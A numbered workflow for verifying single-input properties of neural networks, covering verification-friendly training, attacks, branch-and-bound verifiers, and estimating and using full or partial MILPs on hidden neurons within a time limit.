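1. If you can change the network, train it for verification first. If the property compares two inputs, use a relational method such as SABRE, because the remaining steps are for properties of a single input.
2. Run an attack, then a current branch-and-bound verifier with cuts or clipping, for 10 to 30 seconds per query. If this settles nearly everything, stop.
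3. On about 20 of the remaining queries, try a limit several times longer. Keep the longer limit if it satisfies t < p·T, where t is now the added time and p the added share of queries settled. If the total limit is under a minute or so, stay with branch and bound in any case.
4. Time a few MILP calls on hidden neurons and estimate the total as the number of calls times the mean time per call, divided by the number of processor threads. On CNN-B-Adv, 20,000 calls of 1 second on 20 threads give 1,000 seconds. Counting one call per neuron, the second stage of Hybrid MILP took roughly two to seven times as long as such estimates, so leave a wide margin. If the total doesn't fit the limit, go back to branch and bound.
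5. If full MILPs on the hidden neurons finish in the available time, use them, as Refined β-CROWN does. This is most likely with up to about five hidden layers and 1,000 ReLUs. Otherwise use partial MILPs, with dozens of opened ReLUs in the second hidden layer and fewer in each later one.
6. Spend the remaining time on the output bounds that still fail. If the best solution of a partial MILP already violates the property, run its input through the network. If the violation is real, the query is settled. If not, open more ReLUs, since more time on the same program can't produce a proof.
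7. If the bound still fails and you suspect that the property is false, run the full MILP as a search for any violation, preferably on a smaller part of the input region. If it also times out, report the query as undecided.
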